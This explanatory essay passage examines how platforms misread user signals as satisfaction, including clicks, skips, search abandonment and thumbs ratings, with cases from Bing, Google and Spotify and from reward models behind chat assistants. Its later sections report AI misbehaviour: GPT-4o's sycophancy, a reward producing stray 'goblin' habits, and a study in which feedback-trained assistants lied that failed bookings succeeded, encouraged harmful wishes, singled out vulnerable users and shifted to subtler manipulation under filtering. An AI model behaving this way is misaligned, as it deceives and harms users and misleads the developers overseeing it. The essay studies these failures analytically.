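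One objection is that participants were only doing what they thought the researchers expected. People told that an algorithm pays attention to likes may take this as a hint to press "like". Cen and colleagues reply that the promise of recommendations contained no such hint, because it didn't mention any button and nobody saw the other version. The promise still raised the number of likes, skips and clicks on the player's other controls. They also point out that people who were told about listening time used "like" and "dislike" less, although their instructions mentioned neither. Finally, the promise led people under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips but older people only 1.3 more, although everyone who received it read the same words.

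This reply is good, particularly on the drop in likes, because about half the gap between the group that heard about likes and the group that heard about listening time comes from people whose instructions didn't mention likes. It is less conclusive about the promise of recommendations, which may have made people pay more attention to the task without trying to steer the results. If participants were steering, the promise should also have made them respond more strongly to the description of the algorithm, since they had more to gain. The researchers expected this but found no strong evidence of it. They suggest that people may have relied on their existing beliefs about music apps, where pressing "like" seems the surest way to get more of something.

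After the listening sessions, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in daily life. About 47% described steering, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough, partly because the question gave examples of steering, which may have encouraged people to say yes. ChatGPT also classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share who steered had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them.

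### Ignoring a song one likes

Some participants said they avoided giving a thumbs-up to songs they enjoyed. One explained that they might like only one type of song by an artist and didn't want a feed full of similar music.

Suppose a woman likes to hear an occasional ABBA song. She believes that if she presses "like", five of the next 20 songs will be by ABBA, and that if she ignores the song, none will. Compared with an ordinary song, the first ABBA song is worth one point more to her, and each one after that is worth half a point less. She therefore expects 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1 points from pressing "like" and 0 from ignoring the song. She ignores the song because she likes ABBA only in small amounts.

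She would prefer one ABBA song in 20, but she doesn't believe any button will get her that. Like the Spotify user who ignores a "guilty pleasure" song, she stays silent. If the app takes her silence as dislike, that is an inversion, even if she then hears the better of the two options she thought she had.

Her plan also works only if she is right about how the app learns. If it learns mainly from listening time and she plays the song to the end without pressing "like", she will get the five ABBA songs anyway. If the company later improves the app so that a like brings only one more ABBA song, her history will still suggest that she doesn't want any, which will keep her from getting what she wants.

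Other participants gave ratings that contradicted their opinions in order to steer their recommendations. One hated a Blink-182 song that came up in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and wanted to hear more punk. A recommender that took this rating at face value would be wrong about the song but right about the genre. Another said they clicked "like" on YouTube videos they didn't enjoy and "dislike" on ones they did, to stop the site from pigeonholing them, and used their subscriptions to find what they really wanted to watch. A recommender that took those ratings at face value would infer the opposite of what they thought of the videos.

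These are people's own accounts, and the researchers didn't examine what YouTube or Spotify then recommended to them.

Steering can also mislead a company about whether a new recommender is an improvement. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new recommender and sees more clicks and likes. Users may find its suggestions worse and be pressing "like" more often on the few good ones, in the hope of getting better ones. The company would usually still conclude that users prefer the new recommender.

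## Search engines: failure counted as success, and success as failure

A company can misjudge a change to its product even when no users are trying to influence how the product behaves. This happens easily with search engines, because most people come with a question and want to leave with the answer. Someone who searches many times may like the service or may keep failing to find what she needs. If she leaves without clicking anything, she may have given up or read the answer on the results page.

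### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave people very poor results. Distinct queries per user went up by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

Both figures looked like good news. Bing's executives had made revenue per search and query share long-term goals. Query share is Bing's portion of all distinct queries people send to search engines in a month. Many Bing projects had incentives to raise these numbers.

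The bug increased the number of queries because people who didn't find an answer searched again with different words. It also increased advertising revenue because people clicked on more ads, which looked more relevant next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earning more at first but losing customers over time.

To find a better measure, they split the number of distinct queries into three parts:

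queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends when the user has done nothing on the search engine for 30 minutes.

- Users per month can't help to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version.
- Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back more often.
- Queries per session should fall, because a good search engine answers a question in fewer attempts. But this number also falls when people give up, so a drop is good only if they found what they needed.

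The table shows how the total can mislead, using invented numbers for one month.

| Version | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Poor results, at first | 9.8 | 2.25 | 22.1 |
| Poor results, a year later | 8 | 2.25 | 18.0 |
| Better results, at first | 10.2 | 1.8 | 18.4 |

In a one-month test, the poor results raise total queries by 10% and the better results lower them by 8%. A company that judged by the total would choose the poor results and see the total drop only after people had started to leave. Sessions per user ranks the versions correctly from the start, so Kohavi and colleagues made it a key part of how Bing judges experiments. They also recommend accepting extra revenue only if measures such as sessions per user don't fall.

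The Bing bug is strong evidence that more queries can mean less satisfaction. Microsoft had a control group, and it knew from the bug itself that the results were worse, without having to infer this from users' behaviour. Nobody at Bing mistook the bug for an improvement, so it didn't lead the company to serve worse results on purpose. Kohavi and colleagues don't say how sessions per user, their preferred measure, changed during the bug, so the case doesn't show that this measure would have revealed the problem.

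Counting long sessions as success can also mislead a search engine when it advertises itself. If it pays most for the advertisements that bring in people who have long sessions, it may be paying to send people to pages that frustrate them. Developers of chat assistants face a similar risk if they count longer conversations as success.

### How well sessions per user works

Sessions per user can also rise because a search failed. If someone fails to find a plumber at noon and tries again at two, Bing counts two sessions. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks, which would treat both attempts as one, but they had no good way to identify tasks.

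A bigger practical problem is that the measure changes slowly. How often people search depends largely on how much they need to look up, so even a clear improvement may hardly affect it. In *Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction*, Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues compared several measures in eight experiments on the Russian search engine Yandex. Each experiment tested a change that experts had labelled as an improvement or a deterioration. One change brought back a year-old ranking algorithm, and another swapped two random results near the top of the page.

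| Measure | Right | Wrong | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Abandonment rate | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Time to first click | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Predicted switching | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Sessions per user never moved in the wrong direction, but it failed to detect three quarters of the changes. The abandonment rate, based on searches that end without a click, detected more of them but moved in the wrong direction for one.

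"Predicted switching" was the researchers' own measure. They trained a model on browser records of people who sometimes moved to a rival search engine in the middle of a session, to estimate how likely a session was to end in a switch. One version of the model treated clicks on advertisements and on special results, such as images, as separate actions. It scored an improvement to the special results as a deterioration, because the change affected how often people could click on them. The version in the table ignored the type of result and avoided this mistake. Eight experiments are too few to rank the measures precisely, but they show that a measure can be sensitive and still get the direction wrong.

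### Good abandonment

Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate at the top of the page has no reason to click a result. Search companies generally counted such a search as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called it a "good abandonment" and tried to estimate how common it was.

The three Google researchers randomly sampled queries from autumn 2008 that people had not followed with a click or another search within 24 hours. They used 400 queries per device from the United States, 400 from Japan and 1,000 from China. For each query, they judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it without a click. The table shows the share for which they answered "yes" or "maybe".

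| Country | Phones | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits because they include searches like one for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, where Google's page didn't show the fare. When the researchers looked at the pages, they judged that Google had clearly or possibly answered 70% of all these queries on phones and 56% on computers.

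People judging abandoned searches still had to guess what each user had wanted. Chuklin and Serdyukov, in *Good Abandonments in Factoid Queries*, pointed out that such judgements don't prove that users were satisfied. In *Leaving So Soon?*, Diriye, White and colleagues (2012) instead asked people why they were abandoning a search as they did it. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments had nothing to do with whether the user was satisfied.

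Counting every abandonment as a failure does the most harm when a company improves its results page. Suppose 100 people look up a library's opening hours. At first, 80 click through to the library's site and find them, and 20 give up. The search engine then starts showing the hours on its results page. Now 70 people read them there and leave, 20 still click through, and 10 give up. The number of failures has halved, but the abandonment rate has risen from 20% to 80%.

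*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft now tries to tell good abandonments from bad ones. Trained judges watched video recordings of 3,216 search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded.

| | Successful | Unsuccessful | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| User clicked a result | 4,684 | 325 | 93.5% |
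| User clicked nothing | 1,008 | 887 | 53.2% |

More than half of the abandoned queries had succeeded, but people were still much more likely to click nothing in failed searches (73%) than in successful ones (18%). Knowing only that a search in this sample ended without a click should lower the estimated chance that it succeeded from 82% to 53%. Treating abandonment as mild evidence of failure is therefore right on average, and gets the outcome backwards only for searches like the one for the library's hours. The researchers deliberately included more difficult sessions than usual, so the exact percentages don't apply to all searches.

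When a user clicks nothing, Microsoft's model is more likely to infer success if they spent time on the results without scrolling far and didn't then rephrase their query in a way that suggested they were struggling. Hwang and colleagues measured the model's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that it identifies correctly. On abandoned queries, the model scored 0.68, compared with 0.45 for an earlier rule and 0.5 for guessing.

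A session's score is the fraction of its queries that the model classifies as successful. A session with a single search that succeeds scores 1, while a session in which only the last of three searches succeeds scores 1/3. The repeated attempts that raised Bing's metrics during the bug would lower this score.

The new measure led Microsoft to investigate two changes further instead of launching the first and rejecting the second. The first, a new ranking model, increased clicks but reduced good abandonments, with no significant gain overall. The second worsened an older measure based on clicks but increased good abandonments. Across about 4,000 experiments, the new measure detected a significant change about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did.

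Greater sensitivity is useful only if the score moves in the right direction. Hwang and colleagues checked this in 12 experiments where sessions per user had changed significantly. The new score moved in the same direction as sessions per user in seven, was inconclusive in four and moved in the opposite direction in one. The judges also inferred success from the recordings, and nobody asked the users.

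### AI-written answers above the links

In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries at the top of the results page. Users don't need to click when a summary answers their question, so good abandonment should have become more common.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied the web browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview.

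| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for the query's length and form and for each person's habits. But people would click less and leave more often whether they got their answer or gave up, and the study didn't measure satisfaction. Google may also show overviews mainly for questions with short answers, and the form of a query only partly reveals which questions those are.

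Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, collected 6,589 queries from a commercial search engine. A pop-up below the AI overview asked users to rate their satisfaction with the overview on a five-point scale. The researchers also ran a laboratory study with 31 people.

Search companies have usually treated a visit of more than 30 seconds as a sign that the person found the page useful. If an AI overview appeared above the link, a long visit may mean that the overview left out what the person needed, or that it was good and made them curious about something else. The visit is still evidence that the page was useful, but it doesn't show whether the overview was.

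The table shows how well several methods predicted the ratings in the commercial data.

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule based on clicks and rephrased queries | 0.18 |
| Fixed rule based on the length of visits | 0.29 |
| Language model that reads only the query and the overview | 0.35 |
| Language model trained to interpret each action in context | 0.46 |

The fixed rules predicted satisfaction less well than a method that ignored behaviour and read the overview, although their predictions were not reversed on average. Behaviour became useful when the model also had the text the person had read. The best method uses the query, the overview and the text of any page the person opened to classify each action as suggesting satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, then predicts a rating. In an untrained version of this method, removing the behaviour lowered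 the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35.

Even 0.46 leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained, and people who answer a pop-up may not be typical. But these results are better evidence about satisfaction than the browsing data because they come from users' own judgements.

Companies still use measures that could indicate either success or failure. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports a test of AI search on 1% of the traffic of Baidu, the Chinese search engine. People changed their queries 1.45% less often, viewed 1.04% more pages and spent 0.52% more time, and the number of daily users rose by 1.85%. The paper reports all four as improvements. After the Bing bug, the extra page views and time are unconvincing by themselves, since struggling users produce them too. Fewer changed queries and more daily users make it more likely that search improved, because struggling users would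 probably rephrase more and return less.

### What a click shows about a result

A click is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because people tend to click on results near the top whatever they contain. To measure this tendency, called position bias, Joachims, Granka and colleagues changed the order of Google's results without telling the people searching (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005).

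The researchers gave Cornell students ten questions to answer with Google, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, and tracked their eye movements. In the first part of the study, 34 students saw the normal results. In the second part, software between Google and the students' browsers altered the pages. The researchers got usable eye-tracking data from 16 students. Six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page of about ten results in reverse. None of them suspected that the pages had been altered.

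The average click fell on position 2.66 in the normal order and 4.03 in the reversed order. The reversed figure would have been 2.66 if the students had cared only about position, and about 8.3 if they had clicked on the same pages wherever they appeared, so it was much closer to the result for position alone. The students did notice that the reversed results were worse, since they looked at more of them and clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

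Besides being influenced by position, people settled for worse results when the alternatives were bad. Separate judges had ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked, with 1 as the most promising. Among clicks on the top five positions, clicked results had an average rank of 2.67 in the normal and swapped lists but 3.27 in the reversed list. A click therefore shows only that a result looked better than the others the person considered.

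The top two results show how this can mislead a search engine. The table combines the normal and swapped lists.

| Judges' view | Pages | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result better | 64 | 34 | 2 |
| Second result better | 56 | 15 | 9 |

Users clicked only the first result 53% of the time when it was the better one and 27% of the time when it wasn't, so clicks do carry information about quality. But the first result got more clicks even when the second was better. In that case, a search engine that ranked the two by clicks would keep the worse one on top, where it would go on collecting clicks.

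Joachims and colleagues correct for this by comparing each clicked result with the skipped results above it. The eye-tracking data showed that people mostly read from top to bottom, so someone who clicks on the third result but not the second has probably seen the second and rejected it. If a person clicks on results 1, 3 and 5, the researchers infer that she prefers 3 to 2, and 5 to both 2 and 4. They infer nothing from her click on result 1, which she may have chosen only because it was first.

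In the first part of the study, these inferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Guessing would have matched them 50% of the time, and two judges agreed 89.5% of the time. The rule worked about as well on the reversed list, at 83.0%. When the judges compared the web pages themselves instead of the summaries, the rule matched their preferences 78.2% of the time.

A similar rule assumed that people click on better results as they go along, so a later click shows a stronger preference than an earlier one. On the reversed list, it was right only 28.6% of the time, though the margin of error was almost as large.

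Comparing clicked and skipped results largely corrects for position, but it can't show whether any of the results were good. During the Bing bug, it would still have picked out the best of the poor results. It can also penalise a result for being helpful. If someone reads a date in the summary of the first result and then clicks on the third for more detail, the comparison counts the first as worse.

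### Angry reviews and DecorMyEyes

Search engines also learn from the people who write web pages. Google ranks a page partly by the links that lead to it, treating a link as a kind of recommendation. But people sometimes link to a shop to warn others about it. If Google counts the warning as a recommendation, it makes the same mistake X makes with angry replies.

In November 2010, the New York Times reported that Vitaly Borker, the owner of an online glasses shop called DecorMyEyes, said he deliberately shouted at and frightened some customers because their complaints pushed his shop up Google's results. In a post on a complaints site two years earlier, he had thanked people for their replies and written, "My goal is NEGATIVE advertisement."

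In July 2010, a customer named Clarabelle Rodriguez searched for a brand of glasses and found DecorMyEyes at the top of Google's results, according to NDTV's *Google acts to demote distasteful web sellers*. Many people had also complained about the shop online. But the only evidence that the complaints helped its ranking was Borker's own claim, and he couldn't see how Google ranked his site.

Google rejected his explanation on 1 December. In Google's *Being bad to your customers is bad for business* (2010), Amit Singhal wrote that the shop "wasn't really ranking because of links from customer complaint websites". Many such sites label their links "nofollow", an instruction to search engines not to give them weight.

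Google had an obvious interest in denying the claim, but an outside analysis supported its denial. In Search Engine Land's *No, You Can’t Rank Well Just By Cultivating Terrible Reviews*, Byrne Hobart examined the shop's more than 14,000 links. Most of the complaint sites he checked either named the shop without linking to it or used "nofollow" links. He attributed the shop's rank mainly to links from spam pages, links it had probably paid for and mentions on blogs, including one run by the New York Times.

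The complaints may still have helped a little. In Search Engine Land's *Google's "Gold Standard" Search Results Take Big Hit*, Danny Sullivan found a link on one complaint site that appeared to count, though he noted that further reviews there wouldn't each add more credit. He added that spam sites copying the reviews might drop the "nofollow" label. The evidence suggests that angry reviews were at most a small part of the shop's success. Some news reports, including *Google alters algorithm to combat abusive sellers* (2010), still presented Borker's account as fact.

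Google changed its ranking within days of the article. It considered counting negative comments against a site, but Singhal wrote that this could make it hard to find information about many elected officials and controversial ideas. Instead, Google built an algorithm to detect shops that treated customers very badly, and said it had found hundreds. It kept the details secret so that sellers couldn't get around it. By that evening, DecorMyEyes had fallen from the first page of results for one designer's glasses to somewhere beyond the 20th. The drop doesn't support Borker's theory, because Google was now penalising the shop for how it treated customers, regardless of what had raised its rank before.

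Some of the shop's most reputable links came from news sites. Singhal's reply describes one, in a Bloomberg article about a lawsuit against the company behind the shop. The article's language was neutral, so software that looked for angry words would have missed the problem. Google may have counted the link in the shop's favour, and if it did, a report of a lawsuit helped the shop find more customers.

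## Ratings of chat answers as a training signal

Google has to guess what a click or a link means, while the developer of a chat assistant can ask users directly. Many assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. But people can only rate an answer on what they know when they read it. For example, someone who presses thumbs-up on advice about her tax return doesn't yet know whether the tax office will accept the return.

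### From thumbs to rewards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. A model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers. It then writes its own answers to prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is based on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

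Users don't see most of the answers a model writes during training, so a reward model has to predict how they would have rated them. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same question. If a person preferred answer A to answer B, training adjusts the scores *r* to fit

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability. A thumbs-up concerns only one answer, so there is nothing to subtract. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs from single answers, which he considers unusual but possible. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but the simplest one would be

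P(thumbs-up) = σ(*r*)

With this formula, a score of 0 means a 50% chance that a rating will be a thumbs-up, and a score of 2.2 means a 90% chance.

When one person compares two answers, their strictness or bad mood matters little because it affects both answers equally and cancels out. When people give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer, the rater's strictness, the subject of the question and the language of the conversation can all affect the score.

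### Few ratings, given at once

Most answers get no rating. Users of a Meta chatbot liked 4.0% of its messages and disliked about 3.0%, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). When crowdworkers checked ratings of a smaller version, they agreed with 79% of the dislikes but only 70% of the likes. Lambert can easily see why frustrated people press thumbs-down, but has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up.

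If people who like one kind of answer are more likely to rate it than people who like another kind, the ratings can favour the less popular kind. Suppose 1,000 people get frank comments on a poem they wrote and another 1,000 get flattering ones. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that 5% of the people who dislike an answer press thumbs-down.

| Comments | People who like them | Of those, press thumbs-up | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share of ratings that are positive |
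|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 600 | 2% | 12 | 20 | 38% |
| Flattering | 500 | 6% | 30 | 25 | 55% |

More people like the frank comments, but a reward model trained on these ratings would prefer the flattering ones.

The raters also have a stake in the answer. A poet, for example, is likely to judge comments on their own poem less calmly than a stranger would. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth) probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

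Praise can also accurately reflect what users want and still be a signal that a developer would rather not follow. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which studied what people write back to assistants, found that users tend to praise a model for not refusing inappropriate requests. An assistant trained on this praise would not learn the opposite of what these users wanted, but it could become less safe.

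### Rewards for goblins

A reward model can also reward something that merely tends to appear in good answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The company later found that two thirds of the mentions came from the 2.5% of answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality.

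OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy personality. It compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal tended to give higher scores to answers with those words. The habit of mentioning these creatures then spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only within it. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples reinforced the habit.

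This reward was for a writing style and didn't come from users' ratings, so the model wasn't learning the opposite of what users meant by them. But the case shows that a reward can teach a model behavior its designers never meant to reward, and that the behavior can spread. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still mentioned them. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the behavior.

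### A group that rates harshly

The language of an answer can get credit or blame in the same way. Suppose people who write in Dutch rate equally good answers more harshly than people who write in English. In this invented example, English speakers give a thumbs-up to 90% of the good answers they rate and 50% of the bad ones, while Dutch speakers give one to 50% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones.

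A reward model trained on all these ratings together can predict them perfectly by adding 2.2 points if an answer is good and subtracting 2.2 if it is in Dutch. A good answer in Dutch then gets the same score as a bad one in English.

This does no harm as long as the assistant answers Dutch questions only in Dutch, because every answer loses the same number of points and the better one still scores higher. It becomes a problem if the model sometimes answers a Dutch question in English during training. Dutch questions in the ratings data nearly always had Dutch answers, so the data can't show whether the penalty should apply to the question's language or the answer's. If the reward model splits the penalty equally between the two, the scores for a Dutch question are as follows.

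| Answer | Quality | Penalty for Dutch question | Penalty for Dutch answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, in Dutch | 2.2 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Good, in English | 2.2 | −1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Bad, in Dutch | 0 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| Bad, in English | 0 | −1.1 | 0 | −1.1 |

Training now pushes the assistant towards answering Dutch speakers in English. They may have been complaining about clumsy Dutch and hoping for better Dutch, in which case the system has inferred the opposite of what they wanted. They would probably rate the English answers even lower, and retraining the reward model on those ratings could correct the mistake. But some of them might stop using the assistant and so give no more ratings.

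Asking people to compare two Dutch answers would avoid the problem, since both would carry the same penalty. The developer could also measure each rating against the average for its language, but this would hide any real difference if the Dutch answers were worse.

*Lost in Translation*, an article on AI and South Slavic languages by the translation company Ciklopea, mentions "a popular story from the AI community" that GPT "stopped speaking Croatian" because Croatian users downvoted too many answers. Ciklopea doesn't give a source, a date or the version of GPT, and there is no known first-hand account, so the story is hearsay. The mechanism is plausible, but plausibility also helps a story spread without evidence.

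Even if the story is true, Croatians may not be harsh raters. According to the same article, AI systems mix Croatian with Serbian and switch to Cyrillic mid-sentence. Users anywhere would probably give a thumbs-down to answers with such errors. There is little evidence on how much rating habits differ between languages. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) suggests that people may express dissatisfaction differently across languages and cultures, but its test on Polish, Spanish and Japanese conversations was exploratory, with too little data to train a separate detector for each language.

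### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new model flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

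A signal can lose its influence without changing. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT about his plan to sell ice cream by post. In this example, with invented numbers, the main signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users' ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
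| 40% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The candid answer scores higher overall until the ratings make up a third of the total. Beyond that point, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores candour above flattery by the same margin.

OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good. It had tested the update on standard sets of prompts and in an A/B test, in which the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. It trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

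The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users approve of flattery, a model trained to win their approval will also do well in a test that measures it.

Lambert thinks the reward model for thumbs ratings was probably too easy to over-optimize. In his course, he describes a common pattern in which a model's reward keeps rising during training while its performance on other tests peaks and then declines, because the reward no longer tracks what users find satisfying. That may have happened here, but the A/B test suggests that real users also liked the new model, at least at first. The reward model may therefore have predicted their ratings quite well, and the ratings themselves may have been a poor guide to what satisfies users.

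By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night, the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gets before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some volunteers try new models early.

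### Inversion or too much of a good thing?

OpenAI has admitted that it trained on the ratings. It is less clear how much of the flattery they caused, since the company changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

It is harder to establish what users wanted. A reporter for Fortune (2025) asked ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline, and it called them "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". The praise felt good until the reporter began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea. Many others complained publicly, but people who complain are no more typical than people who press thumbs-up, and OpenAI hasn't published a survey of what users thought of the update.

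For people who enjoyed the compliments without taking them seriously, the update provided too much of something they liked. Their thumbs-up ratings accurately showed what they liked, but OpenAI gave those ratings too much weight. This fits the company's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The man with the ice cream plan is in a different position if he asked to find out whether the plan would work. He presses thumbs-up because he mistakenly believes the answer is accurate. Unlike the smoker who wishes to quit, he doesn't have two conflicting wants. Training on his rating makes the accurate assessments he wants less likely, which is an inversion. The update probably had both effects, but nobody knows how many users were in his position.

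### Models trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from the year before the update. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, they collected new conversations, then trained the assistant to write more answers like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like those with a thumbs-down.

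They used four settings in which a user might reward a bad answer.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | Enjoying the action after choosing it | To leave out the risks |
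| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except some about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Versions of Google's Gemma 2, including one with more than three times as many parameters, also became more harmful.

The booking assistant is the clearest example of inferring the opposite of what a user wants. The user wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking system has returned an error. She tends to press thumbs-down if the assistant reports the error, and presses thumbs-up if it tells her that the flight is booked. She would rate the two answers very differently after finding out at the airport that she had no ticket. A developer who treats her thumbs-up as a sign that she got what she wanted will train the assistant to report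 failed bookings as successful, which leaves her without a ticket.

The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy-style chats vulnerable. The vulnerable users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the other users were independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

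A calculation shows why. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 point and a thumbs-down −1, and the vulnerable 2% of users give a thumbs-up to harmful answers and a thumbs-down to good ones, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone harmful answers earns an average of −0.96, and giving everyone good answers earns 0.96. Giving each group the answers it rates highly earns 1. That is only 0.04 more than good answers for everyone, but the model in the experiment still learned to treat the groups differently. Interpreting each person's ratings separately would have helped Facebook's superhiders, but it would make this problem worse, because the vulnerable users' ratings really do differ from everyone else's.

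Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the data.

Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it taught the assistant to replace lies about the booking with subtler attempts to put users off the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

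The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad answers, and concede that the setting with risky actions is unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how often real ratings would have these effects. It does show that misleading ratings can influence a model even when they are few, because the model can learn to recognize the users who give them. Paid raters offer some protection, since the assistant usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

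### Ratings before and after acting on advice

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real ratings of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could weaken a user's own judgement by distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them or taking over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. Claude models classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

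Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had a severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common kind of severe risk. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, collected over about a year, in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average for all three kinds of risk. The pattern was similar across subjects, so the result doesn't just reflect a few popular topics.

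The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then come back to say things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. When people had acted or made judgements against their own values, the ratings of those conversations were well below average. But when users had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, most went on believing it, and the ratings were still above average.

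These results suggest that asking for a rating later would help only in some cases. A woman who sends her boyfriend a scripted message may find out the same evening that it was a mistake, but someone who now believes that the neighbours are spying on him may be just as grateful to Claude a month later.

However, the comparison is between different conversations, and nobody rated the same advice twice. The low ratings after people had acted are also less surprising because the classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs-down. The data omit people who regretted a message but never returned to the chat. The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so the high ratings don't prove that people liked the answers for their risky parts.

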